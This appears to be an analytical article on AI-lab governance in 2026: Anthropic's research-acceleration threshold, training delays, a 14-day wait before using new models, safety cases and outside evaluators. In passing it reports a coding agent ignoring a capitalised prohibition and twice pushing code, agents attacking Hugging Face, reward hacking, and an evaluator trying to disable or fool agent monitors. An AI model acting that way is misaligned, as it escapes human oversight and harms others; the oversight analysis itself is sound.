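| 14 August | Progress has sped up by less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | The company has met the threshold |

Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on its observations of current ones. An earlier version of its policy similarly counted both projected and observed progress. Forecasts can be wrong, but if a company waits until it has observed a full year at double speed, it will already have made the extra year of progress.

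In a new warning to investors, Anthropic also said that it had failed to detect large increases in research speed promptly in the past and might do so again, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing of 2 November. Anthropic added that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models on its own without effective human oversight, and that it was considering a policy change to keep people in control of the models' development.

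On 5 November, co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress, the company's position relative to its policy, and new safety measures. In the filing five days later, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met but announced no specific response, saying only that it was evaluating the implications. At that point, the threshold therefore lacked the third part of a stopping rule, a required action.

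### Pauses in 2026

Companies stopped some work in 2026, mostly for reasons other than reaching a threshold for automated research. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its later 30-minute rule for severe alerts has a clear trigger and a deadline, and staff can start a pause without first agreeing on the cause.

Anthropic's best-documented delay was to its next base model. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced it on 30 November, along with other measures, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the sequel to a September essay that called on AI companies to slow down. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It planned to use the time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January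 as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees moved to safety work and that Amodei called the delay "very substantial".

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions how anyone outside Anthropic could check its delay to pretraining. Nobody else saw the original date or will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. The delay was also older than the headlines suggested, since the company had already told investors in its first filing, on 26 October, that it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month.

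The critic nevertheless believes the delay was real, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The delay had a stated purpose and an approximate length, but no published standard for judging whether the purpose had been achieved. Anthropic could, for example, have named a kind of attack that an outside team must fail to carry out before training starts. The company also kept releasing finished models, so the delay affected future capabilities more than current sales. It held some newer models back from general release until its classifiers against misuse improved.

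### A wait before a new model builds the next

Amodei also announced a rule that applies to a self-improving pipeline. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, staff will not use it for research intended to make future models more capable. They can still use it for safety, alignment and security work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

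The wait keeps a generator out of the loop while people test it. It costs less than its length suggests, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model makes research *g* times as fast as the previous one, a wait of *d* days delays the research by

d × (1 − 1/g)

| Speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days lost | 10 days lost | 15 days lost |
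| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days lost | 20 days lost | 30 days lost |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |

A company therefore loses more by waiting when the improvement is large, which is also when extra testing is most useful. If models arrive as quickly as Anthropic's three internal ones did between July and October, a 90-day rule could leave one model still off limits when the next is ready.

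The exemption for safety work is hard to define. An engineer who uses the new model to build a better scorer makes reward hacking easier to catch, but also gives the next model a better training signal. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic would decide for itself which work qualifies. It compares the rule to written instructions for coding agents, and cites an agent that ignored a prohibition in capital letters and twice pushed code it should not have. Anthropic could enforce much of the wait by giving only approved safety projects access to the new model and letting an outsider inspect the list of projects.

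### Requiring a safety case before a training run

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. Anthropic's risk reports resemble one, but they mostly concern models the company has already built. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events only up to 15 July. By October the company had finished training more capable models.

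If a developer had to justify a training run before starting it, the justification could still affect whether the run goes ahead. For a run in a self-improving pipeline, the developer would need to state what the new model is likely to be able to do, which parts of the pipeline it could edit, how people would detect sabotage or theft, and which results during training would lead the developer to stop the run. A reviewer could then check whether the developer kept to its own conditions.

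Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist, so the evidence would have to come from smaller models and from forecasts. A case based on that evidence could give false confidence if the new model behaved differently. Anthropic's decision of 10 November relied on such forecasts, so the company evidently considers them good enough for some purposes. A developer could also split the run into stages, test the partly trained model at each one, and update the case.

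METR's May review shows why someone outside the company has to read its argument. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but Anthropic's argument did not establish it. If a developer's conclusion is right, events won't reveal that its reasoning was poor, and the developer may reason the same way about a more dangerous model.

### What different outside checks can do

An outsider's usefulness depends on what they can see, who can put pressure on them, whether they can publish, and whether anyone has to act on their findings. The following table compares checks that already exist with two that a company or legislature could set up:

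| Check | Access | Independence | Publication | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the February risk report | The report and some private material | METR accepts no payment | METR published its original and updated reviews | None |
| METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews | No payment, but free use of models | Anthropic could redact private information | None |
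| Embedded evaluators | Similar to an employee's | Depends on who can replace them | Depends on the agreement | Only if the agreement grants it |
| Auditors whom the company pays | Set by contract | The company can hire someone else next time | Set by contract | Only if the contract grants it |
| Inspectors under a law | Set by law | The company can't dismiss them | Set by law | A law could grant it |

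Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for a long period. In his September essay, Amodei named METR as a suitable organisation for this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported the idea. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a small precedent, in which a researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems. The researcher tested the software that monitors the company's AI agents by trying to disable or fool it, which would have been impossible with only a written description of the monitors.

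Evaluators with more access tend to have less freedom to publish. METR could publish its full judgement of the February report, while Anthropic heavily redacted the November assessment. Letting evaluators give an unredacted report to a public authority that can keep secrets could ease this trade-off. Thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows.

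Securities law turned out to be an unexpected source of information. Anthropic disclosed both its training delay and its decision on the threshold in filings, where false statements to investors are risky. The law doesn't give outsiders access to a company's laboratories, and because the filings are written for investors, they cover safety mainly where it could affect the business. Companies with no plans to sell shares to the public don't have to file such documents.

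Anthropic's own structure also includes a check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission. The trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders will largely control the company through a special share and that, together with employees, they can overrule the trust. The decision on a costly stop would therefore rest largely with the people who built the company.

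### Whether limits should be mandatory

The argument for mandatory limits starts from competition. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept no such limits. The article also says that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue last quarter, and that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay regardless of how its business performs. A company in that position has strong reasons to keep any pause short. A rule that binds all its competitors would reduce the disadvantage of stopping.

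Anthropic has also warned investors that AI models could pass on flaws to the models they help build, where the flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company said new models might also arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and add safeguards. A compulsory wait could reduce these risks by giving the company more time.

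Amodei proposes five principles for legislation and regards them as a minimum. Thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's earlier call for a voluntary slowdown, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

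Opponents of early regulation can argue that little is known about which measures work. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress. He preferred that companies adopt rough commitments quickly and revise them as problems appear, much as they develop their products. A legislature that had fixed a threshold in 2024 might have chosen a test on which models now score near the maximum.

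Karnofsky suggested that critics judge companies by how often they revise their commitments and whether they resolve open questions. Critics would also need to ask whether each revision makes the commitments stronger or weaker. Anthropic's February revision of its policy, for example, removed the requirement to stop, nine months before the company met the threshold for accelerated research.

Limits could also cause a country to lose its lead. Hürriyet Daily News cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail the best closed models by about four months. Based on the figures in the table above, a 90-day wait would use up 15 days of that lead if the new model made research 1.2 times as fast, or 45 days if it doubled the speed. Those losses would be substantial if they recurred with every model and foreign developers didn't wait, but a single wait would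 not eliminate the lead.

Whether a limit slows safety work depends on what it stops. A ban on all use of a new model would also keep it from the people who test it for flaws and build better monitors. Pausing only the next training run lets them keep working, and Anthropic moved staff to safety work during its delay. A long pause in training would still hold back research on problems that appear only in more capable models.

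A law would also need a trigger that an inspector can check. An inspector could check the logs to see when a model finished training and which projects used it afterwards, provided the company has to keep the logs and can't edit them. A company and a regulator could argue for months about whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, because the answer depends on the choice of benchmarks, the baseline period and how much credit AI deserves.
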